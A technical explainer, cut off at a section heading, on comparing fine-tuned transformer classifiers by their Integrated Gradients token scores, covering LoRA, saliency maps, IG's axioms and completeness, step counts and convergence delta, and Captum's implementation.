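# Comparing Fine-Tuned Transformer Models with Integrated Gradients Token Scores

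## What does it mean to compare two models by their token scores?

A token score is a number that estimates how much one word, or piece of a word, in a language model's input contributed to its output. Researchers mostly compute token scores for a single model, to find out why it gave a particular answer, but they also compute them for two models on the same text and compare the results. The two may be alternatives for the same task, or one model before and after additional training. Researchers hope that a difference in scores indicates a difference in what the models rely on. Integrated Gradients (IG), a standard method for computing the scores, adds up a model's sensitivity to its input along a path from an uninformative input to the real one.

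Suppose two sentiment classifiers, A and B, were fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model to label film reviews as positive or negative. Both label "a slow but lovely film" as positive, but IG gives the highest score to "lovely" in A and to "slow" in B. This difference may mean that A responds to words of praise while B has learned an odd association with slowness, but it can also have several other causes. Understanding them requires some knowledge of how a classifier turns text into a label.

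### From text to a prediction

Both classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list has about 30,000 tokens for BERT, a Google transformer that much of the research on token scores uses as its test case (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Common words such as "slow" usually make one token each, and rarer words break into several. BERT-type classifiers are old for the field but still in use. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts them first among the model families suited to fast, bounded decisions such as spam filtering.

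Every token on the list has an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training (768 of them in the smaller version of BERT). BERT adds a vector for the token's position and another for the text segment it belongs to, and the sum enters the first of twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic. After one layer, the vector at the position of "lovely" can already carry information about "slow" and "but". A token score therefore belongs to a word at the input, while any vector deeper in the network may mix information from several words.

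To classify a text, BERT places a special token at its front and uses that token's final vector, C, as a summary of the whole. Multiplying C by a matrix W with one row per class gives one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

If the positive class has a logit of 2 and the negative class a logit of −1, the probability of "positive" is about 0.95. A generative model computes logits in much the same way at the last position of the text, but its matrix has a row for every token on the list, so the logits rank possible next tokens. An attribution method (any method that produces token scores) needs a single number as its target, which may be a logit, a probability or the difference between two logits.

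### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining gives a model its general command of language. BERT learned this mainly by guessing hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower task, here predicting the labels of reviews. In Devlin and colleagues' procedure, fine-tuning adds only the matrix W but adjusts every number in the network, including the embeddings.

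That becomes expensive for large models, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ untouched and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

A square matrix with 768 rows has 589,824 entries. If B has 768 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 768 columns, together they have 12,288. Only these are trained, and since B starts at zero, the model behaves exactly like the pretrained model when fine-tuning begins. For RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million parameters instead of 125 million. Their model reached 95.1 percent accuracy on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, compared with a published 94.8 percent for full fine-tuning.

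The placement of the added matrices matters for token scores. Hu and colleagues put them only in the attention part of each layer. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the current documentation of a popular software library, describes a similar default, and users must explicitly ask for the embeddings to change. So two LoRA classifiers from the same pretrained model normally share their embeddings and represent "lovely" with the same input vector. After full fine-tuning, the two models have slightly different vectors for the word, which complicates any comparison of scores that start from the embedding.

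### Gradients and saliency maps

Suppose raising the first of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "lovely" by 0.01 raises the positive logit by 0.02. The slope is then 2. A gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each input number, taken for vanishingly small changes. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as a measure of sensitivity. They also give a simple way to estimate importance from it, called gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by its input number and adds up the products. For a toy embedding of two numbers, 0.5 and −0.2, with slopes of 2 and 1, the token's score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2), or 0.8.

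A gradient describes only how a model responds to small changes around one input. A logit can level off once the evidence is strong enough, and then small changes to a decisive word barely move it. IG therefore collects gradients along a path from a baseline, an input meant to represent missing information, to the real sentence.

The set of token scores for one input is a saliency map, which most tools display as coloured text. For the film review, the two maps might contain these invented numbers:

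| Token | Classifier A | Classifier B | B minus A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| slow | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| but | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| lovely | 1.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

If the target is the positive logit and the scores are signed, "slow" slightly lowers A's positive logit and raises B's. The last column shows the score differences. When B is a further-trained version of A, A is the reference model, B is the updated model, and the differences may describe what the extra training did.

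Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, built a browser interface for such comparisons, which displays two models side by side on the same text. In one of their examples, the maps of a BERT classifier marked "not" and "ultimate" as important in the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". When they removed "not", the prediction became strongly positive, and when they replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive. The edits confirmed that both words mattered and also showed how they worked together, which a list of separate scores does not show.

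Readers can misjudge a word's importance when scores are shown as colours. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 sentences with random colouring to each of 50 crowdworkers and asked how important a given word was to the model. Short words got lower ratings than their colour warranted, and word length still affected the ratings when the colours came from real IG scores. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colouring of adjacent words also changes how important a word seems. When a reader compares "slow" in two models' maps of the same sentence, the word's length is the same, but its neighbours are coloured differently. Plain numbers or bar charts are safer for this comparison, and in the 2022 study bar charts removed the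 effect of word length.

### Why compare at all?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced another attribution method, LIME, made an early case for comparing models by their word scores. Crowdworkers saw word-level explanations of two text classifiers side by side. One had been trained on data with many features removed because they do not carry over to new text. The workers were good at choosing the classifier that would generalise better, even though the other had higher test accuracy. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) damaged a film-review classifier by shuffling a quarter of its weights, which cut its accuracy from 85.8 to 79.8 percent. Scores for words and phrases helped people tell the damaged version from the intact one. Both experiments tested whether people could identify the better model overall, which is easier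 than identifying what either model relied on in a particular sentence.

Recent work more often compares a model with an earlier version of itself. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks how a classifier's token scores change between consecutive passes over the training data, and treats this change as a signal of when the tokens it relies on have stabilized. Continued change after that point would be consistent with the classifier relying more on shortcuts, superficial cues that happen to predict the label.

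Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, explain why the comparison must include the earlier model. They used LoRA to fine-tune a small generative model on harmful medical advice and applied IG to its answers. In a sample prompt, "headache" had the highest score in the updated model. That score could not show what fine-tuning had changed, because the word might have mattered just as much before. When they subtracted the earlier model's scores, "mild" had the largest increase in all three fine-tuning runs. They call such differences "primarily correlational". The subtraction alone does not show how the change in a word's score is connected to the change in the model's advice.

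### Four ways to get different maps

The natural reading is that classifiers A and B rely on different words. Perhaps B was trained on reviews by festival critics who use "slow" as praise, so the word actually pushes B towards "positive". If so, replacing "slow" with "long" should change B's prediction more than A's.

The scoring settings may also differ. If someone scored A for the positive class and B for the negative class, a high score for "slow" in B would be expected. The method for condensing each token's hundreds of numbers into one can differ too. Some people add the numbers, which keeps the sign, and others take the length of the vector, which is never negative. Every score in B's column of the table is zero or above, so 1.2 could be the size of an influence without its direction. The baseline can also vary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding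 of a "mask" token, which its model learned during training to treat as the absence of a word. According to the same paper, models that write text from left to right have no input with that meaning, and the usual substitutes, such as a vector of zeros, are unlike anything those models saw in training.

A third possibility is that the scores differ by chance. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times from the same pretrained weights and kept the best run. Only the order of the data and the starting values of W varied. If A and B were two such runs, they might really rely on different words, but we could learn nothing about their training data from the difference, and a third run might resemble either one. How much scores vary between runs is an empirical question that other research has studied.

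Finally, IG may give wrong scores for one or both classifiers. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG performs poorly for large language models because the path from a zero baseline passes through inputs far from any the model would normally receive, where quirks of its circuitry dominate the gradients. This concern applies to the finding about "mild", since Ciaperoni and colleagues used a zero baseline on a generative model. Agreement between three fine-tuning runs makes chance a less likely explanation, but it does little to rule out an error in the method, which all three runs would share.

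More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the maps alone are not enough to tell them apart. Rescoring both classifiers with identical settings tests the second explanation, and retraining them with new random seeds tests the third. Testing the other two requires changing the input and observing how the output changes.

### A convincing map and a correct one

Most readers will judge the two maps, without noticing, by whether they highlight the words a person would choose. A's map looks right because it highlights "lovely", and B's looks wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A's map may be plausible but unfaithful if the model actually responds to something else, and B's may be faithful to a model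 that relies on the wrong words.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflected the model's computation. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that when people judged whether reviews were deceptive, highlighting random words was enough to raise their trust in the machine's predictions.

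Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone who could recognise the correct explanation would not need one. They treat a heat map as a claim about which words matter, which can be tested by, for example, deleting the top-ranked words and checking whether the prediction changes. They also point out that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives different maps for models with the same decisions is unfaithful. This does not count against IG in the film example, because A and B agree on one sentence and may disagree on thousands of others. The assumption is also doubtful, because two procedures can reach the same answers by different routes, and that possibility is largely why comparing models is interesting.

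No direct measurement settles such disputes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem, with proxy tests whose results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg advised researchers to stop looking for methods that are faithful everywhere and to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. For example, IG could be faithful enough for short film reviews but useless for long conversations.

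For the film review, the disagreement between "lovely" and "slow" raises three separate questions. The first is what a score of 1.8 measures, given the target, the baseline and the arithmetic used to compute it. The second is whether 1.8 in classifier A and 0.5 in classifier B are on the same scale. If they aren't, the −1.3 in the last column of the table has no clear meaning. The third is whether the difference predicts anything about the classifiers' behavior, such as which of them will change its classification when the reviewer deletes "slow". Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, two scores can be exact and exactly comparable but still fail to predict what happens when the sentence changes.

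## How does Integrated Gradients divide a prediction among its inputs?

In the film-review example, classifier A gives "lovely" a score of 1.8. It is easier to see what such a number measures if we shrink the classifier to a function of two inputs. Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains "lovely" and 0 if it doesn't, let x₂ do the same for "superb", and let the output be

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

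The output is 1 if either word is present and 0 if both are missing. The slope for x₁ is 1 − x₂ and the slope for x₂ is 1 − x₁. When both words are present, both slopes are zero, so gradient times input gives each word a score of zero, even though only these words could have produced the output. Deleting just one word doesn't change the output either, because the other keeps it at 1.

This levelling-off is called saturation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) pointed out that gradients mislead when the local slope is zero, and proposed DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG as another solution that still uses gradients.

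### Adding up slopes along a path

For the two-word function, we can use the baseline (0, 0), a review with neither word. The straight path to (1, 1) raises both inputs together, so both equal α at a fraction α of the way along it. The slope for x₁ at that point is 1 − α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 1/2. Since x₁ moves a distance of 1, its score is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of 1/2, and the two scores add up to 1, the full rise in the output.

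The general formula is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the target as a function of the input, x is the real input written as a list of numbers, x′ is the baseline, and i is the position of one number in that list. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the real input. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of F for the i-th number at that point, and the integral is the average of this slope along the path. The i-th number's score is therefore its change from the baseline multiplied by this average slope.

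Gradient times input has a similar form, xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ, but it uses only the slope at the end of the path and measures distance from zero. It estimates how much the output would change if the input became zero, assuming the slope stays constant.

In a text classifier, the inputs xᵢ are the entries of the token embeddings, so a token's score combines the attributions of hundreds of entries. Choosing the baseline x′ is a separate and difficult problem.

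### Why the scores add up

Write g(α) for the output a fraction α of the way along the path, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum of every input's slope times the distance that input travels:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

The fundamental theorem of calculus equates the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 with g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the IG scores, so

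Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, applied to a straight line. In the earlier table of invented scores, A's five scores add up to 1.8. If they are signed IG scores and the special tokens stay fixed, A's positive logit is 1.8 higher for the review than for the baseline. The other four scores cancel, so the total equals the score for "lovely". B's scores add up to 2.0.

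The derivation does not require a straight path. Any smooth path between the same two points gives the same total, but the division among the inputs can change. If we raise x₁ to 1 before changing x₂, "lovely" gets the whole score of 1 and "superb" gets 0. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with the function x₁x₂. A path between opposite corners of a unit square divides the square into two areas, which are the two scores. The areas always add up to 1, and the diagonal path makes them equal.

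The derivation requires slopes to exist. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, so they have a kink at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas showed that this is too weak and proved completeness under two stricter conditions. The output must change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and slopes must exist at almost every point of the path itself. The second condition fails for max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two inputs, on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the whole path lies along the kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use this function as an example where IG does not exist.

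### Replacing the integral with a sum

In practice, software approximates the integral by computing gradients at m evenly spaced points and averaging them:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

For the two-word function, this sum gives each word a score of 1/2 − 1/(2m), which is 0 with one step, 0.45 with ten and 0.495 with a hundred. The one-step score equals gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this holds for any model when the baseline is zero.

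The error depends on how quickly the slopes change along the path. Swain and Singhi (2024) derived an approximate upper limit on the error in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*. For evenly spaced points, this limit halves when the number of steps doubles. They also measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output for Inception-v3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 images. The average gap was 71 percent of the change with 16 steps, 37 percent with 32, 17 percent with 64 and 7 percent with 128. Placing more of the points where slopes change fastest reduced the 16-step gap to 40 percent but made almost no difference at 128 steps.

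Most tools call this gap the convergence delta. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought it within 5 percent, and advised developers to check it and add steps if necessary. Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps. The number varies just as much in recent work. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies a related method, which integrates over pathways inside the network, to an image model and reports a gap below 1 percent with as few as 8 steps. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for most of its baselines and 2,048 for five of them. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested 100 to 1,500 steps on four families of language model. The delta levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen converged more slowly and was given 1,000.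 Using the same number of steps for two models therefore does not make their scores equally accurate.

A small delta is also weaker evidence than it looks. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the delta equals the numerical error in the integral of all the scores combined. Errors in individual scores can cancel out in that total. Consider

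F(x₁, x₂) = x₁²/2 + x₂ − x₂²/2

Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the slope for x₁ is α and the slope for x₂ is 1 − α, so the exact scores are 1/2 each. A single step gives scores of 1 and 0. These add up to the right total, so the delta is zero, but each score is off by 1/2. Swain and Singhi therefore treat the delta as a lower bound on the true error. A stricter check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

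### Flat stretches of the path

IG includes gradients from the steep part of the path, which a single gradient can miss, but it also includes gradients from the flat part. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much each part contributes in three image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90 percent of its rise. In Inception-v3, this point was on average 28 percent of the way along the path.

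By completeness, the scores from the remaining stretch add up to only 10 percent of the rise. Yet their total size, ignoring signs, was on average about 2.5 times that of the scores from the steep stretch. This can happen because the output can stay flat while its slopes for individual inputs are large, if the inputs' effects cancel. For example, if one input raises the logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the logit doesn't change, but the inputs get scores of 3 and −3.

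Miglani and colleagues also tested which scores best identified the pixels that mattered, by removing high-scoring and low-scoring pixels and comparing the effects on the output. On Inception-v3, scores from the steep stretch alone got 0.28 on their measure, compared with 0.25 for ordinary IG and 0.16 for the flat stretch. The ranking was the same for the other two classifiers. These are older image models, so the ratios may not hold for text transformers, but the mechanism does not depend on images. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the total.

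IG can divide up a change in a probability or a change in a logit, and the two sets of scores can rank words differently. With two classes, the slope of the probability p equals the slope of the difference between the two logits, multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so a probability target shrinks the contribution of any part of the path where the model is already confident.

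### The axioms and what they rule out

When a map looks strange, the model may be behaving strangely or the attribution method may be faulty. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could reliably distinguish these cases, so they instead listed axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have.

Sensitivity concerns an input that differs from the baseline in one place only. If the output differs too, that place must get a score other than zero. Plain gradients fail this, and the standard example is a network with a single input:

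f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat up to the input x = 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. Along IG's path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. Gradient times input does not strictly violate sensitivity on the two-word function, because two inputs differ from the baseline there. It does violate completeness, because its scores add up to 0 instead of 1. Its total can also be too high. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2 when the output is 1.

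A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any input that does not affect the function's output. This rules out methods that give every word some credit regardless of its effect.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, however differently their designers built them. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a pair of such networks:

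f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g, because it computes scores layer by layer and the two networks have different layers. This axiom is the most important one for comparing models, because without it, scores could differ between models that behave identically. But it applies only if the models agree on every input, including the artificial ones along the path. Two classifiers that assign the same labels to a test set rarely meet that condition.

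Linearity requires that if a model's output is a times one function plus b times another, its scores are a times the first function's scores plus b times the second's. IG satisfies this because gradients and integrals combine in the same way. For example, the two-word function is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. "Lovely" scores 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1/2 for x₁x₂, so its total is 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2, as before. Linearity rules out methods that take absolute values or rescale each set of scores to a fixed maximum. It also applies to the difference between two models, under conditions that need separate treatment.

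The last axiom, symmetry, concerns two inputs that can swap places without changing the function. If they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the real input, they must get equal scores. This excludes the path that raised x₁ first and gave "lovely" all the credit.

### Is IG the only method that satisfies them?

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods, which integrate gradients along a path, are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They also claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Later papers found counterexamples to both claims.

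The first claim relied on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its users. In that setting, costs never fall when someone demands more, and nobody's share is negative. Classifiers are different, since a word like "slow" may well lower the positive logit. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) also noted that the theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction. Their counterexample uses the function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, then lowers x₂ back to 0. This satisfies all four axioms but gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, even though the word x₂ represents is absent from both the baseline and the input. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether a method that uses no path could satisfy the four axioms.

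Lerma and Lucas disproved the second claim. Symmetry constrains a path only when two inputs share a starting value and share an ending value. In all other cases the path can curve, and they gave a rule that produces a curved one. They considered their example artificial and did not see it as a reason to abandon the straight line.

To repair the first claim, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their real values, no score may be negative. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. That still leaves many methods besides IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved several results that single IG out:

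| Methods under consideration | Conditions that only IG meets |
|---|---|
| Methods using one monotone path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| The same, for smooth (analytic) functions | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity |
| The same, for smooth (analytic) functions | A fixed rule for dividing products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation |

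Affine scale invariance means that scores don't depend on the inputs' units. If an engineer converts an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, the scores stay the same. This property closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found, because it requires a method to use the same path shape, stretched to fit, for every baseline and input. Symmetry makes that shape straight when all inputs rise together from 0 to 1, so it must be straight in every case.

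Some of the other conditions are harder to justify for text. Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, scores measured from a zero baseline are proportional to the inputs' values. This makes sense for investors sharing a return, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that it seems less natural for machine learning. Symmetric monotonicity is more relevant to comparing models. If one function's slope for an input is at least as large as another's everywhere between the baseline and the real input, its score per unit of change in that input must be at least as large too. Few pairs of real classifiers will meet this condition across the whole region.

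Even with these results, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method".

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms restrict how a method may divide a change in output. They do not guarantee that the result corresponds to what a reader means by importance. Consider the two-word function again, beside the function x₁x₂, whose output is 1 only when both words are present:

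| With both words present | Either word is enough | Both words are necessary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Output after deleting one word | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, each word | 0 | 1 |
| IG from (0, 0), each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |

IG gives the two functions identical maps, although deleting a word has no effect on one function and reduces the output of the other to zero. Both maps are exact and satisfy every axiom. The score of 1/2 is an average over a path on which both words fade in together, and it is not the effect of removing one word from either function. Likewise, a score of 1.8 for "lovely" does not mean that A's positive logit would fall by 1.8 without the word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

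Reasonable methods can also disagree without either being wrong. The Shapley value, another rule from economics, switches inputs from their baseline values to their real ones in every possible order and averages the change in output each input causes. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), and the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is smaller along the whole path, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

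The axioms also don't ensure stability. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that in networks with ReLU units, a slight change to the input can cause a disproportionate change in the IG scores. The noisy scores that Miglani and colleagues traced to flat stretches are also compatible with every axiom. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and cite an impossibility theorem on combining desirable properties.

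In one of the original experiments, Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Phrases such as "how many" got high scores for numerical answers, as a person would expect. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", "charles" got a high score for a yes-or-no answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned an undesirable correlation. It may well have, but the axioms alone cannot confirm it. The user could test it directly by replacing "charles" with other names and seeing whether the prediction changes.

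## How does each token of a transformer get one score?

IG's formula requires every input to be a number that can change gradually from its baseline value to its real one. A tokenizer turns text into numbers, but they are only positions in a list. If "slow" were token 4,000 and "lovely" token 8,000, token 6,000 would be whatever word was at that position, not a word halfway between them.

### Why the path runs through embeddings

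The documentation for PyHealth, a software library for medical prediction models, gives an example of the problem. The diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes is number 245, and the padding token, a filler without content, is number 0. A path of four equal steps from 0 to 245 passes through 61.25, 122.5 and 183.75, and the embedding table has no entry for any of them.

Rounding 61.25 to 61 makes the lookup possible but leaves no usable gradient, because the output then changes only in jumps. In PyTorch, a neural network framework, converting to a whole number also prevents derivatives from being calculated through that step. Someone replying in the forum thread *Integrated gradients with captum and handmade transformer model* traced one user's failed calculation to this conversion.

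Embeddings do not have this problem. The point halfway between the toy embeddings (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.2) is (0.25, −0.1), and the rest of the network can process that vector like any other. Captum's *FAQ*, part of the documentation for Meta's open-source attribution library, therefore tells users to compute scores at the output of the embedding layer and then add up the scores across each token's dimensions.

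The vector (0.25, −0.1) is a valid input, but it probably isn't the embedding of any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path through the embeddings of real words. This makes the integral harder to compute accurately. With ordinary IG, a user can reduce the error by placing more points on the line, but adding more words to the path is impractical. The paper instead inserts extra points between neighbouring words on the path, which brings back some artificial inputs.

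### The calculation in Captum

Captum's version of the method for text is Layer Integrated Gradients. The user chooses a layer, a target and a baseline text. For the review "a slow but lovely film", the layer could be BERT's embedding block, and the baseline could be a text of the same length with a padding token in place of each word. Captum's source code then does the following:

1. It runs the model on the review and records the chosen layer's output, called its activation. With five words and two special tokens, the activation h is a table of 7 × 768 numbers.
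2. It runs the model on the baseline text and records the corresponding table, h′. Any additional arguments, such as position numbers, are the same in both runs.
3. It computes points on the straight line between the two tables, h′ + α(h − h′).
4. It runs the model once more for each point. A hook, a small function attached to the layer, replaces the layer's own output with the interpolated table, and the later layers compute the target from that.
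5. It takes the gradient of the target with respect to every number in the interpolated table.
6. It averages these gradients over the path and multiplies the average by h − h′.

For token i and dimension j, the result is

Sᵢⱼ = (hᵢⱼ − h′ᵢⱼ) × Σₖ wₖ × ∂F(h′ + αₖ(h − h′)) / ∂hᵢⱼ

Here F is the part of the network between the chosen layer and the target, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. If a token has the same activation in both runs, hᵢⱼ − h′ᵢⱼ is zero and so is its score. Captum can also skip the final multiplication, but it then outputs an average gradient, which does not satisfy completeness.

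If the user passes no baseline, Captum uses zero. Because the input at this stage is still a list of token numbers, zero means token number 0, not a vector of zeros. Token 0 is the padding token in BERT and the start-of-text token in RoBERTa.

By default, Captum uses 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which determines both the points αₖ and their weights. With m points, it gives the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. For the two-word function 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), a single Gauss–Legendre point, at α = 1/2, gives each word the correct score of 1/2. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a guide to the method, describes this rule as the fastest of the library's five.

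Networks with kinks are harder to integrate. In the same guide's example, Captum scores the function ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) at (5, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and 100 steps. The output stays at zero for the first third of the path and then has slopes of 1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂, so the exact scores are 10/3 and −4/3. Captum returns 3.3428 and −1.3371. The two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the convergence delta is 0.0057 even though the first score is off by 0.0095.

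Each step also needs its own copy of the input in memory. Captum can process the copies in smaller batches, which takes longer but avoids reducing the number of steps.

### Using the convergence delta

Captum computes the convergence delta by running the model on both texts without a hook and subtracting the change in the target from the sum of the scores. A positive delta therefore means that the scores add up to more than this change.

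A delta is large or small relative to the change in the target. A delta of 0.05 is 2.5 percent of a logit change of 2, but 100 percent of a logit change of 0.05. Captum's film-review tutorial, which uses a small convolutional network instead of a transformer, takes 500 steps and gets deltas between 0.00005 and 0.0007 for six short reviews. Its code prints each delta beside the predicted probability, but the delta is an error in the logit, because the scores divide up the logit.

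The number of steps needed also depends on the purpose. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) tested IG for finding words that an attacker had swapped to fool a RoBERTa news classifier. The word ranking stopped improving after about 25 steps, but the attack detector's F1 score continued to rise, from 0.803 with 10 steps to 0.839 with 100. Score differences require more accurate scores than rankings do because they depend on the actual values, and the errors of the two models can add up. Captum's default of 50 steps is far below the 500 or 1,000 that *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* used for generative models.

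Users can increase the number of steps for only some baselines. *XU-RS* used its larger number of steps for only five of its 128 baselines, so the whole calculation took 73,216 gradient evaluations instead of 262,144. *XU-RS* did not run the calculation with the larger number for all 128, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

Sometimes more steps hardly help. Transformers contain an operation called layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

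LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. (Real models also scale and shift the result by learned numbers.) Doubling x doubles the numerator and almost exactly doubles the denominator, so the output barely changes. On a path from a vector of zeros to (1, −1), the normalised vector is almost exactly (1, −1) after 1 percent of the distance. Nearly all the change happens close to the baseline, between the points where the software evaluates the gradient.

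*LibraGrad* (2024) proves that with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the approximate scores for the normalisation shrink to zero as ε does. The delta is then about as large as the change in output that the scores should explain, so the error is visible in it. Doubling the number of steps from 50 to 100 does not fix the error, because the points are still too far from the baseline. The proof concerns a path that enters the normalisation at exactly zero, which a path starting from the embeddings of padding tokens generally does not do.

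### Where in BERT to compute the scores

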